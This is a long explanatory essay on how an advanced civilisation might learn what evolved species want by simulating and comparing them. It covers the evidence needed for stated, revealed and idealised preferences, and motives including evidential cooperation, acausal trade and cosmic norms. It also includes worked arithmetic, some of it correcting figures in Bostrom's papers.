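# How advanced civilisations might learn what evolved species want by simulating and comparing them

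## What does it mean to learn what an evolved species wants?

Natural selection shapes wants as well as bodies. Animals want food, warmth and mates, and some want company. Humans also want revenge, fair shares and a good future for people they will never meet. Philosophers, economists and writers on decision theory have asked whether a civilisation far more advanced than today's could find out what evolved species want, including species it cannot visit. It might simulate a species' origins and circumstances and see what the simulated creatures pursue. It might also compare many species and look for what they have in common. The literature on this question is small and speculative, consists mostly of working papers and forum posts, and borrows a good deal from evolutionary biology.

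In most of these writings, the civilisation doing the learning is *technologically mature*, meaning that it has most of the capabilities physics allows. Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) describes a stage at which humankind has acquired most of the technologies that we can already show to be consistent with physical law and with limits on material and energy. A civilisation at that stage could turn whole planets into computers. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a forum essay of March 2026, instead emphasises building powerful AI, commanding large energy budgets, sending out space probes and carrying through plans over extremely long periods. Computing power matters most for learning what a species wants. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever entities' preferences dominate at the scale of the whole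 cosmos. It lists the ability to run vast quantities of simulations of human-like histories and situations among the host's likely technologies.

The *investigating civilisation* is the one trying to learn what a species wants, and the *studied species* is the species in question, whether real, simulated or hypothetical. A *simulation study* uses computer models of a species' evolution, history or situation to learn its preferences. A *comparative study* uses similarities and differences among many species or cultures to infer what species tend to want.

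Astronomers have found no aliens, so nobody knows of an advanced civilisation that has carried out either kind of study. The 2026 essay likens the study of artificial superintelligence, one possible member of a cosmic host, to astrobiology, because both are would-be sciences with nothing to experiment on. It also treats the claim that anyone could discover a cosmic host's preferences as an assumption that still needs support. Human research on the question is also thin. In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (2023), Jim Buhler knew of nobody working on it, although he thought it no harder than modelling how aliens would spread through space, which several people had done. The evidence therefore consists of arguments, theorems about what an observer can infer from what data, and small experiments on Earth.

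### Whose wants?

Such a study might have three different targets, which an invented case helps to separate. The Tarn are burrowing animals on a planet where winter lasts thirty years. They store food together, keep strict accounts of who contributed what, and have recently begun to build radio telescopes. An investigating civilisation wants to know whether they would prefer a certain lifeless moon to be left bare or settled.

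If the Tarn live within reach, the investigators can read their granary accounts, dig up older burrows, and learn the language to ask them what they want. They can then use simulation as a supplement, building a model of Tarn society, checking it against the record, and using it to guess how the Tarn would answer questions that have never come up for them.

If the Tarn were so far away that no signal could cross the distance, the investigators would not know that they exist. They could simulate a million planets with long winters and get a thousand species of hoarding burrowers without learning which of these, if any, matched the real Tarn, whose history may have depended on one landslide. To learn about this species in particular, they would need some fact about its planet, or a theory showing that long winters and burrows can lead to only one outcome. Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity,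 and Utility Diversification* (2014) describes the same obstacle with humanity as the unknown species. Distant superintelligent AIs that wanted to do humanity a favour might be unable to do it directly, because they may know nothing about the particular individuals who live on Earth.

Thought experiments can hide this difficulty by supplying the missing facts. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes the Namuhs, an invented species that could exist only under slightly different laws of physics. In the story, a trustworthy scientist reports that they care only about other Namuhs, and not about simulated ones. A real investigator would have no such informant. The report would also be useless to anyone hoping to help the Namuhs, because they don't care about anything that happens outside their own region.

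The investigators might instead have no special interest in the Tarn and ask what share of all evolved species would leave the moon bare. They would then need a fair sample of evolved species. A thousand simulated hoarders would be good data even if none matched a real species, provided that the simulations did not produce hoarders more often than nature does. The result would be a set of probabilities. The forum post *Babyeater's dilemma* assumes a result of this kind. In it, a future humanity has run many simulations of how alien worlds evolve and has found ten possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how much someone wants them). A civilisation that reaches humanity's level is equally likely to end up with any of the ten.

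Oesterheld thinks this broader target is easier, at least for his purpose of benefiting distant agents who reason as he does, because he only needs to know that he benefits many of them, not which ones. How much easier depends on how values are distributed, and he sketches two possible maps. On the first, the values that species actually hold form small clusters with empty space between them, so a near miss serves values that nobody holds. On the second, they fill a compact region, so a near miss still helps some agents, though somewhat different ones from those intended. Oesterheld says the placements on his maps have no factual basis, so the maps aren't evidence for either distribution.

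The investigators must also specify which species they are counting. Species that evolve, those that build telescopes and those whose civilisations last may want different things. A companion paper, Oesterheld's *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, considers whether collapse and extinction affect which values are found across civilisations. If quarrelsome species tend to destroy themselves, a survey of survivors will make evolved species look more peaceful than they generally are.

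There are many intermediate groups to study between one unreachable species and the full range of evolved species. In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* (2024), Richard Ngo imagines a mature science of how civilisations develop, which he calls "psychohistory" after Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. (Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of the other.) He expects early theories to cover civilisations that began with human-like species, and later ones to cover stranger species on Earth-like planets, then very different planets, then other laws of physics. The theories would become less detailed at each stage, so humanity might come to know in detail the other paths it could have taken, but have only hazy guesses about life under different physics.

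### What counts as wanting

An example from Oesterheld shows why "what does she want?" can have more than one right answer. Steve is holding a glass of water. A woman says she is very thirsty and asks to drink from it, not knowing that the water is poisoned. Oesterheld expects most people to say that Steve should not let her. Her *stated preference* is to drink the water, but her *idealised preference*, meaning what she would want with better information or after more reflection, is to leave it alone.

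Economists often use a third notion, *revealed preference*, which an observer infers from a person's choices rather than their words. The woman would drink if Steve handed her the glass, so an observer who relied on her choice would reach the same conclusion as one who relied on her words. Either observer would poison her by acting on that conclusion.

What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. Oesterheld gives several cases in which choices may fail to reveal a preference. People resolve to exercise and then do not, so an observer has to decide whether the resolution or the inaction reflects what they want. Readers care deeply how a story ends but hardly ever try to pressure the author. Some people want things that are mathematically inconsistent or physically impossible, which no choice could secure. A civilisation studying the Tarn would find little trace of such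 wants, even in a perfect record of everything the Tarn had ever done.

Each notion requires different evidence. To collect stated preferences, the investigators need a language and speakers who are honest with them. To infer revealed preferences, they need a record of choices and some idea of what the choosers believed at the time. Drinking the water is evidence of a different preference if the woman knows about the poison. For idealised preferences, the investigators need to know what someone would choose in circumstances that never arose. Simulation has an advantage over observation here, because with a good enough model of the woman, they could run the scene again with a warning label on the glass. Adding one fact is an easy case, and philosophers disagree about how much further to go, into moral argument or years of reflection.

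The question about the moon concerns *far values*, which are what someone wants for distant places, times and beings, as opposed to their own surroundings. A Tarn may be fierce about the neighbours' grain but have a generous view on moons, or no view. An investigator who watched only daily life in the burrows could therefore collect a lot of data and learn little about what a Tarn wants for the moon. Oesterheld considers only far values, because the agents he hopes to cooperate with are so remote that humanity's whole world is a distant place to them, and theirs is to humanity.

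### How much to simulate

A simulation study can begin at very different points in a species' story, and the starting point decides what the investigators must already know.

The most ambitious kind of simulation starts before the species exists. The investigators set up an early stage of life on some planet, let populations mutate and compete, and wait for creatures with wants to appear. They need no description of the studied species, because the simulation produces one. They start so early because the source of a want may lie deep in the past. In Cato Unbound's *Adapted aliens* (2014), the economist Robin Hanson quotes two examples from the anthropologist Jerome Barkow. In one, a species' ancestors competed mainly with a rival species, each preying on the other, rather than with bands of their own kind. Their descendants might feel an automatic hostility towards any other intelligent species.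 In the other, nobody knows whose children are whose, so hereditary rank cannot arise. Hanson grants that such reasoning might work for aliens a thousand years ahead of humanity, but doubts it would for very advanced ones. If he is right, a simulation that stopped at the first radio telescope would show what a young civilisation wants, but could mislead investigators about an old one.

A study of a society takes the species as given and varies its history. Ngo suggests imagining that the Industrial Revolution had happened in China instead of Europe, extrapolating the civilisation that would have followed, and predicting what it would care about, such as preserving Confucian teachings. Charlie Guttman's *Alien counterfactuals* (2022) proposes using economic history and evolutionary biology to run models of how civilisations form, and then checking whether human society is unusual. Wants that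 appear in every version of history probably come more from the species than from accident. Bostrom's best-known case, the "ancestor-simulation", is also this kind of study. It covers the entire mental history of humankind, but it starts with human brains and does not have to evolve them.

A still smaller simulation would contain a single mind. Bostrom called this a "me-simulation" in a 2003 paper. One person is simulated in full, and everyone around them is a "shadow-person", simulated only well enough that the full person notices nothing odd. Bostrom is unsure how much computing this would save, and whether anything could behave exactly like a real human without having conscious experience. People also acquire many of their wants from other people, so inaccurately simulated companions could change the wants that the investigators hope to measure.

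The smallest simulation covers a single choice. Bostrom's 2014 paper gives an example in which both parties are AIs. An AI on Earth finds a distant superintelligence within its own model of the world, and works out how that superintelligence would answer a hypothetical message describing the AI on Earth and asking for instructions. This seems to take less computation than replaying evolution, but it requires a model of the chooser. That model could come from observation if the species is within reach. Otherwise it would have to come from theory or from one of the larger simulations.

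Scale is separate from *fidelity*, which is how much of the real system's detail a simulation reproduces. The alien worlds in *Babyeater's dilemma* are entire evolutionary histories in coarse outline, while a model of one choice might follow every synapse. Bostrom's standard in 2003 was that the simulated people should not notice any irregularities. By that standard, a simulator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, represent the stars in compressed form, and fill in what a microscope would show only when somebody looks. A study of wants needs a different test, which is whether leaving out a detail changes what the creatures end up wanting. Some details that nobody would notice missing could still fail this test, because a mutation is a molecular event that can affect what creatures want even when nobody observes it.

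### Comparison as a second route

An investigating civilisation doesn't need to simulate anything if it has enough real species to compare. Suppose it has visited forty species that store food, and thirty-five of them punish cheats even when they lose more by punishing than they lost to the theft. If those species evolved separately, this is *convergent evolution*, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, and it suggests that storing food tends to produce this want. Whatever sets the five exceptions apart is a clue to the cause. If all thirty-five descend from one punishing ancestor, the investigators have seen the want arise only once. Cultures that have copied from each other raise the same problem.

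Oesterheld divides the possible methods a little differently. One could survey the values that people on Earth actually hold, or study the processes that generate values, mainly biological and cultural evolution, and extrapolate to other planets. Simulation would be a way of doing the second. He thinks understanding the processes would be enough in principle, but that predicting their results is probably very difficult in practice. So he recommends combining the methods by starting with human values and asking whether evolution systematically favours each one. Values that evolution favours should be common elsewhere, while those that humans hold by coincidence should be rare. He also warns against inventing just-so stories about why some human practice had to be universal.

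Humans have barely begun to make this comparison. Earth has millions of species, but only one has developed advanced technology, and they all share a planet and an ancestry. Buhler points to work by the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum and by Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller, who reason from evolution on Earth to what aliens may be like. He takes this work as a sign that the subject is tractable, though he grants that it doesn't focus on aliens' moral preferences.

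An advanced civilisation with no neighbours could try to make up for the lack of real cases by simulating other species and comparing them. Ngo proposes something close to this. Theories of how civilisations develop would at first rest on humanity's history alone, simulations could then test them, and any aliens that humanity met would provide much more data. Simulated species would be weaker evidence than real ones because one civilisation would write all the programs, based on the only biology it knew. A mistake in the program would appear in every simulated species and look like a universal want.

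## Why would an advanced civilisation want to know?

Studying what other species want would take computing power that a civilisation could use for its own projects, so it would need a reason to begin. It might want to help other species, or to know what sort of neighbours it will meet. It might also want to learn about civilisations it will never meet, because some writers think it could cooperate or trade with them without any contact, and could discover, or help to set, norms that hold across the whole cosmos.

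### Helping other species and meeting them

A civilisation that wishes the Tarn well would need to know whether they would prefer shorter winters or bigger granaries. Bostrom's 2024 paper suggests that a cosmic host might care about the welfare of individuals in places it does not control, and about the choices they make there. This concern can also be a reason not to intervene. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm, and who could legally inject a serum that guarantees it. They might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy, while still hoping for that outcome. A civilisation with the same attitude would need to know which kinds of help the Tarn would resent.

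Benevolence alone justifies only some of the possible studies. If a species is out of reach, learning what it wants is useful only if it cares about what happens in the investigators' own region. The Namuhs do not, but Tarn who want lifeless moons left bare everywhere do. A civilisation they never hear of could give them some of what they want by leaving the lifeless moons in its own region bare.

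A civilisation that cares nothing for the Tarn may still need to predict them. Suppose they live 20,000 light years away. The civilisation would see them as they were 20,000 years ago, and a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 40,000 years to arrive. By then, the Tarn would have had 60,000 years to change from what the civilisation observed. They might be willing to trade, or they might have the automatic hostility that Barkow imagined. The 2026 forum essay on the cosmic host points out that such delays leave little room for negotiation, which favours policies settled in advance. To settle on one, the civilisation would need to forecast how the Tarn will behave.

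An expanding civilisation should expect to meet others if Finnveden's rough estimate for humanity in *Implications of ECL* is anywhere near right. On that estimate, if humans never left home, aliens would eventually take about two thirds of the space humans could have reached first, and the rest would stay empty.

### Cooperating with strangers

The reasons for studying species that are permanently out of reach come mostly from decision theory, starting with the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player $1, and cooperating earns the other player $3. Each player gets $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect they get only $1 each, while if both cooperate they get $3 each.

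Now suppose the players are two computer programs with identical code, an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023). Neither can affect the other, but both will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $1 each and $3 each. A program that reasons this way will cooperate. In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds *superrationality*.

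Oesterheld adapts Hofstadter's version of the prisoner's dilemma for twenty people who think alike. Each can cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. If all cooperate, they get $38 each, and if all defect, they get $5 each. A lone defector would get $43, but nobody in such a group should expect to be the only one who thinks of defecting. Hofstadter compared the decision to that of a schoolchild dividing 507 by 13, who does not choose the answer and can expect other competent children to get the same one.

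*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* applies this reasoning to the universe. If the universe is vast or infinite, it probably contains many civilisations that reason similarly about such problems but want different things. Oesterheld describes someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She could reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or create a thriving society that distant agents would value at 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art has filled her world with interesting things and neglected the suffering in it. Each could do a great deal for the other's values while giving up little that she values herself. If they reason alike, each agent's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too.

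Oesterheld works out when this pays. Suppose that *n* agents always make the same choice as one another. Each can produce a benefit b_u for its own values, or a benefit b_other for each of *k* agents picked at random. If all of them help themselves, each gets b_u. If all of them help others, there are *n* helpers, and each has a *k/n* chance of picking any given agent. That agent can therefore expect n × (k/n) × b_other, which is k × b_other. Helping others is better when

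k × b_other > b_u.

This rule gives an agent's own values no priority. If each agent can help only one beneficiary, it should help a stranger whenever the stranger would gain more than the agent itself would. The rule assumes that the agents face the same options, that their gains are comparable, and that helping one agent's values neither benefits nor harms the others.

Perfect correlation is also unrealistic. Suppose each of the others matches this agent's choice 80% of the time and makes the opposite choice 20% of the time. With many agents, one that helps others can expect 0.8 × k × b_other. One that helps itself can expect b_u, plus 0.2 × k × b_other from those who choose differently. The agent therefore does better by helping others only when 0.6 × k × b_other is greater than b_u, which means k × b_other must exceed 5/3 of b_u. If the others match its choice only 50% of the time, its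 choice gives no information about theirs, and no value of b_other is large enough to make helping others the better option.

On this calculation, very weak correlations would make cooperation hopeless. Oesterheld replies that there are a great many agents. If one agent's decision makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, it can expect ten million more cooperators. But *n* cancels out in the calculation above, because a larger population contains more agents who need help as well as more helpers. The number of agents matters in a different way when many share each set of values, because an agent's decision to help itself is then also evidence about what others with its values do.

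*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) gives an example with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share the chooser's values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or spread $3 evenly over everyone's. Choosing either option raises the probability that another agent chooses it too, by 0.2 percentage points if that agent shares the chooser's values and by 0.1 if it doesn't. Taking the dollar is worth about $21 to the chooser's values, and cooperating is worth about $30. Halving both probabilities roughly halves both totals, so cooperating is still worth more. The ratio between the two probabilities matters much more. With these payoffs, cooperating becomes worth less than taking the dollar once the chooser's influence on agents with other values falls below about a third of its influence on agents that share its values.

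Critics concentrate on that ratio. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents may correlate much more strongly with those who share their values. He thinks this undermines the case for cooperation by humans and early AIs, and probably by advanced superintelligences too. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden guesses that the ratio is about a third, but says he feels clueless about it. In Nguyen and Aldred's example, a ratio of exactly a third would tip the balance narrowly against cooperating. Nobody has measured the ratio, but a civilisation that could simulate many species might be able to, by checking whether creatures with different values reason about these problems in the same way.

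### Why cooperators need to know each other's values

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet to gain from this kind of cooperation:

1. It cares about what happens in the world, and not only about its own actions or state of mind.
2. It cares about what happens in the distant regions where other cooperators may live.
3. Other cooperators can work out its values in enough detail.
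4. They have some power to serve those values.
5. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does.

The third condition gives a civilisation a reason to study what others value, because without knowing this it cannot estimate b_other, and so cannot tell when the inequality holds. The civilisation does not need to identify the particular civilisation that might help it. Nguyen and Aldred describe three agents in a circle, each able to benefit only the next. If they reason alike, each has reason to give, although none can return the help to the one that helps it. The civilisation would therefore want to know about cooperators in general, including those that could never help it.

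A civilisation may not need an exact description of a species' values to help it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of them but lacks boredom, and so replays one excellent experience until the end of time. If every species' values are this fragile, help based on a slightly wrong description might achieve nothing. Oesterheld thinks this overstates the danger. He would find a universe of repetitive happiness dull, but far better than one full of suffering. He also observes that people help each other all the time, although most of them could not describe even their own values in detail.

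Some broad guesses need no simulation. Nguyen and Aldred expect that agents who think about evidential cooperation would usually rather have more resources than fewer. But more detailed knowledge could change what a civilisation does. Finnveden considers someone who wants both to reduce suffering and to bring about a particular kind of good future. If ten times as many distant agents share her view of suffering as share her picture of a good future, but she correlates with them half as strongly, work against suffering becomes five times as valuable to her as before. A civilisation might estimate that factor of ten by surveying evolved species.

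Treutlein's model shows how much the gains from trade can depend on what agents believe about each other's values. Agents of two types each divide their resources between their own values and the other type's, with diminishing returns. If every agent is certain that all the others share its values, no trade is possible. If utility grows with the square root of resources and each type believes that half of all agents are of the other type, the best symmetrical deal raises its expected utility by about 41%. If each believes the other type's share is a quarter, the gain is about 5%, and at a tenth it is under 1%. The gains shrink quickly because each type gives less to the other and also expects fewer agents to give to it. With logarithmic utility, they shrink more slowly. Investigators who at first doubt that others have different values could therefore gain a lot from learning that others'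 values do differ.

Finnveden's other essay roughly estimates the effect of cooperation as a whole. It starts with a civilisation that cares about others only as far as their values overlap with its own, and Finnveden guesses that the average overlap is 18%. With the ratio of a third mentioned above, evidential cooperation would make helping a random distant civilisation about two and a half times as valuable as it would otherwise be. Finnveden calls his inputs terrible and settles on a range of 1.5 to 10 times. A civilisation that already cared a lot about distant species would gain only a little more reason to help them.

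Knowing too much can undermine this kind of cooperation. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a postal worker who predicts people's answers almost perfectly tells a player of the twenty-person game that eighteen of the others will defect. Her own choice now gives her hardly any evidence about theirs, so she loses her reason to cooperate. The same would happen if he told her that everyone was going to cooperate. Investigators who simulated distant civilisations closely enough to see what they decided would be in her position. They would do better to learn what others want without learning what they do. Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to cooperating before the information arrives, but Finnveden warns that no existing formal decision theory reliably protects the agents who follow it from being harmed by information.

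### Trading by prediction

Acausal trade requires closer knowledge of the other party than evidential cooperation does. An agent in evidential cooperation relies on its similarity to others and does not need to check that any one of them cooperates, whereas a trader has to predict how a partner would respond to the trader's choices. In their companion piece, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred suggest that learning a lot about the partner seems to help trade and hinder evidential cooperation. They suspect that this is because different kinds of information are involved. The postal worker's story fits that explanation.

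An example from Ngo, which Nguyen and Aldred quote, shows what the parties could gain. One society has come to value individual happiness above everything, and its people are often solitary. Another values close relationships, and its people often suffer for love. Each society's leader could also serve the other's values with little sacrifice, and would accept a deal to spend a tenth of its time doing so. To make that deal without contact, each leader must know that the other kind of society exists and what it wants.

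In a 2014 paper on "porous values", Bostrom asks how to build an agent that others could trade with using few resources. He wants a fallback in case people build a powerful AI and fail to give it the values they intended. A porous value concerns a huge volume of space but leaves nearly all of it free for other uses. His example is an AI that wants at least one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file, in every Hubble volume, a region about as large as the observable universe. The AI cannot put files in distant regions, but an AI there can make one with almost no resources, in return for some influence over what the first AI does at home.

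Bostrom works through the case of an AI that would otherwise turn everything into paperclips. It can reach a hundred billion galaxies. Leaving aside a negligible term, its utility is its success at making paperclips multiplied by

1 + (0.1 × the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie).

If the fraction of cookie-builders rises from zero to 1%, the multiplier rises from 1 to 1.001. If paperclips are proportional to galaxies, the AI should then give up at most about one galaxy in a thousand, or a hundred million. Bostrom's paper gives a billion, which is ten times too many. A billion would be justified only if the weight in the formula were 1 instead of 0.1, or if the fraction rose by ten percentage points instead of one. Starting from a higher fraction would lower the limit, because the same rise would then increase the multiplier by a smaller proportion.

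The mistake affects his conclusion. He assumes that the alien AIs capture 1% of the surplus from the trade, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence within that group. Together these assumptions divide the total by a million, so humanity would get a hundred galaxies rather than the thousand the paper gives. That is still a vast amount for a species on one planet, so his point that a little motivation goes a long way still holds.

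The trade also depends on what each side knows. An alien AI has to guess which file to make. Bostrom wants a recipe that a superintelligence could find but a civilisation like today's could not, and he thinks a superintelligence would have the resources to try a septillion different files. The designers also need to know something about the population. If they told their AI to care about the fraction of all Hubble volumes with a cookie, and only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contained a superintelligence, nothing the aliens did could noticeably affect its utility. The designers would also have to avoid rewarding aliens for copying themselves to gain influence.

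### Finding norms, or setting them

Some rules might apply to everyone, whatever deals particular civilisations make. Bostrom (2024) begins by claiming that a cosmic host probably exists. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, and if humans live in a simulation, somebody is running it. The host may care about regions it does not control. It may also influence them by making its own conduct depend on its model of what people there do. This requires those people to care about the host's region and take this dependence into account. The host's members could come to share norms because their values converge as they mature, or because they coordinate despite having different values, either by interacting or by modelling one another.

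Bostrom thinks that newcomers would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. He compares a newcomer to a passenger in a sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. The passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if they are strong enough to close it. Norms might also be part of what makes something right, or the host might know more about morality than a young species does.

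A newcomer who accepts this needs to learn the norms. Bostrom suggests that people could at least consider what moral views observers with different evolutionary origins might reach, which is a very small comparative study. Established members also have reasons to study newcomers. One member might want a young species to behave a certain way because it expects another member to model that behaviour and respond to it. If no norms exist yet, civilisations that want to propose some would need to know which ones evolved species could accept, and how much weight to give each.

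The 2026 essay sets out the assumptions behind this argument as a ladder, in which each rung depends on those below. The lowest rung is that rationality is a useful way to think about aliens and superintelligent AIs. The next rungs are that some advanced civilisations can coordinate on a large scale, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos, and that some of these preferences bind others morally or give them prudential reasons to comply. The top rung is discoverability, meaning that a superintelligence could find out what the preferences are. Without discoverability, the norms might be real and binding but useless as guidance. The essay expresses doubt that reasoning or simulation could establish even that a host exists, and suggests that astronomical evidence may be necessary. The search for existing norms therefore depends on a longer chain of unsupported assumptions than any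 other motive for study.

### Reasons not to bother

If all civilisations come to want the same things after enough reflection, an advanced civilisation could learn what the others want by consulting its own conclusions. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously. He thinks humanity's failure to converge so far is weak evidence against it, because technology may change the conditions profoundly. Complete convergence would remove most of the case for evidential cooperation and trade, since agents who share all their values have nothing to exchange in Treutlein's model. They might still need to coordinate. For example, if they all wanted a proof of some theorem to exist somewhere and had no use for a second copy, they would have to avoid duplicating the work.

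Even if civilisations eventually converge on wanting the same things, they may want different things before then. The Tarn have only just built radio telescopes, and anyone who wants to help them now, or expects to meet them soon, must know what they want at this stage. A civilisation also can't tell from its own history whether others converge with it. It might have to simulate the development of many species to find out, so it might need these simulations even if convergence is real.

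Investigators might be able to tell in which direction a species' values differ from their own without knowing the details. For instance, a species that lays thousands of eggs and abandons them might care less about each of its young. This partly answers a related worry, that a civilisation can predict only values that resemble its own and so learns nothing useful from trying.

Other civilisations may not be interested. The 2026 essay describes some that have no wish to influence anyone, and others that might lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. This weakens any prediction that advanced civilisations in general would run such studies, but has little effect on the reasons of those that do care. Finnveden's calculation excludes agents with purely local concerns, since they have no comparable choice to make. A civilisation that wants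 to be left alone may also have to predict its neighbours' behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, whom the essay cites, argue that even a society that agreed not to expand could produce splinter groups that expanded anyway.

The most serious disagreement is about what makes a choice rational. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the act that causes the best results, while under *evidential decision theory* it should choose the act that gives the best evidence of good results. No one can causally influence a distant civilisation's choice, so a causal decision theorist sees no reason to help it in the hope that it will do the same. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% gave the evidential one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour the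 causal answer.

Critics of treating one's own choice as evidence can point to cases in which doing so looks foolish. Imagine that a gene causes both a fatal throat disease and a taste for chewing gum, while gum itself gives some protection. Gum-chewers die more often, yet everyone is better off chewing. Someone who avoided gum because chewing suggests having the gene would be making a mistake. Oesterheld replies that the gene produces this correlation, whereas two agents who cooperate do so because they follow the same reasoning. Several decision theories treat the two cases differently, so an agent following one of them can chew the gum and still cooperate.

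He also notes that a causal decision theorist who expected someone to copy her tomorrow would commit today to cooperating with the copies, because her commitment would cause theirs. But this argument does not extend to civilisations that already exist far away, because nothing she does now can affect how they reason.

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that even people who think causal decision theory is probably right can have reason to act as evidential decision theory recommends. In its version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds a dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second box holds ten doses if a reliable predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only the second, whatever the second contains. But taking only the second is evidence that ten people will live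 instead of one. In a large universe, many similar agents face similar choices, and the chooser's decision is evidence about what all of them will do. This multiplies the stakes under evidential decision theory, while under causal decision theory they remain one life.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct should hedge by giving weight to the theory under which more is at stake. Suppose someone gives evidential decision theory a probability of only 1%, and the predictor and the correlations are perfect. If lives count equally under both theories, twelve agents, including the chooser, are enough to make following evidential decision theory the better choice. The argument depends on comparing stakes across theories in this way, and an infinite universe creates further difficulties. It also applies only to altruistic agents. A selfish civilisation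 that accepted causal decision theory would have no reason to learn what species beyond its reach want, though it would still have to predict the species it might meet.

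## How would a simulation study be run, and what would it cost?

To run a simulation study, investigators would choose starting conditions, run a program many times and measure the results, as in any other large computer experiment. They would need what Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, calls a large social simulation, which models at least tens of thousands of minds, some of the thinking inside each one, and the ways they interact. Saad lists the study of how values change as one possible use. Suppose the investigators want to use such a program to find out how often evolved species would leave a lifeless moon bare.

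### Setting up and running the study

The civilisations begin by choosing planets. If they care about evolved species in general, they draw planets at random from those their telescopes have found, and add the kinds that telescopes tend to miss. If they care only about hoarders like the Tarn, they draw planets with long winters.

Next they decide where in history to begin. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) discusses the earliest possible start, a simulation of an entire universe, and what physical device could run it. A later start needs less computation but assumes more. A run that starts with the first burrowing animals, for example, assumes burrows. If the run starts with the first granaries, it assumes most of the Tarn's preferences about food, and can show only how later politics and technology shape their view of moons.

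The investigators can test how much detail the simulation needs. They might run fifty histories with daily weather and the same fifty with monthly averages, then compare what the creatures want at the end. If the results match, they can use monthly averages from then on, which take less computation. Fifty histories would reveal only a large difference, so they should repeat the check from time to time.

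They then run each planet many times with different random events, because a single landslide can change the course of a history. To learn why some species want bare moons, they change one condition and keep the rest the same. For example, they could take a thousand planets with thirty-year winters, shorten the winters to three years, and run them all again. Individual histories will diverge for trivial reasons, so they compare the two sets as a whole, not planet by planet.

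Changing one condition at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of conditions. Long winters might produce hoarders only among animals that live in groups, and a study of solitary animals would then show no effect of winter length. Ten conditions with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 runs would allow about ten runs for each.

Simulated creatures are in some ways easier to study than real ones. In 2003, Bostrom pointed out that a sufficiently powerful simulator could keep track of what every simulated brain believes. The investigators could therefore look up what a Tarn believed when it made a choice, which an outside observer would have to guess, but they would still have to infer what it wanted. They could also save a run and put their question about the moon to a copy while the original history continued undisturbed. Running copies takes additional computing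 power, and if the copies can suffer, their suffering counts morally against running them.

Finally, they weight the results by how common each starting condition is. Suppose half the species in the study come from planets with long winters, and 80% of those would leave the moon bare. The other half come from planets with mild winters, and 20% of those would. The plain average is 50%. But if only 1% of real planets have long winters, and both kinds of planet are equally likely to produce species, the correct average is 20.6%. If planets with long winters are instead ten times as likely to produce a species that builds telescopes, about 25.5% of telescope-building species would leave the moon bare. They could estimate the factor of ten from the simulations, but they would have to get the 1% from astronomy.

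### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that the investigators have 10,000 independent runs, each of which yields one species, and that half of these species hold some value. The standard error of that estimate, which measures how far chance is likely to push it from the true figure, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005,

or half a percentage point. That is probably more precise than they need. To halve the error, they would have to run four times as many histories.

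Rare values take more runs to find. If a value arises on average once in 10,000 runs, the chance that it never appears in 10,000 runs is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The investigators would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A value that rare could still matter to them, because in a universe with a trillion civilisations, about a hundred million would hold it.

More runs cannot correct a mistake that all of them share. Suppose the true share of species that would leave the moon bare is 50%, but the programmers have made theft slightly too profitable, which raises the simulated share to 60%. Ten thousand runs will give about 60%, with a standard error of half a percentage point. A million runs will give about the same answer with a standard error of a twentieth of a point, so the investigators will only become more confident in a wrong answer. They could ask separate teams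 to write programs from different assumptions, and treat the spread between the programs' results as part of the uncertainty. This would expose mistakes that differ between teams, but not mistakes they all make.

### The cost of replaying a history

Bostrom's 2003 paper estimates the cost of simulating the entire mental history of humankind. It starts with a single brain. One estimate scales up from the retina, part of whose work engineers had already reproduced on computers, and gives 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. Another uses the number of synapses and how often they fire, and gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Sights and sounds add almost nothing, because the senses take in only about 10⁸ bits per second. Bostrom then multiplies:

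100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

He gives the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but the factors multiply to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷, so the published range is roughly ten times too low.

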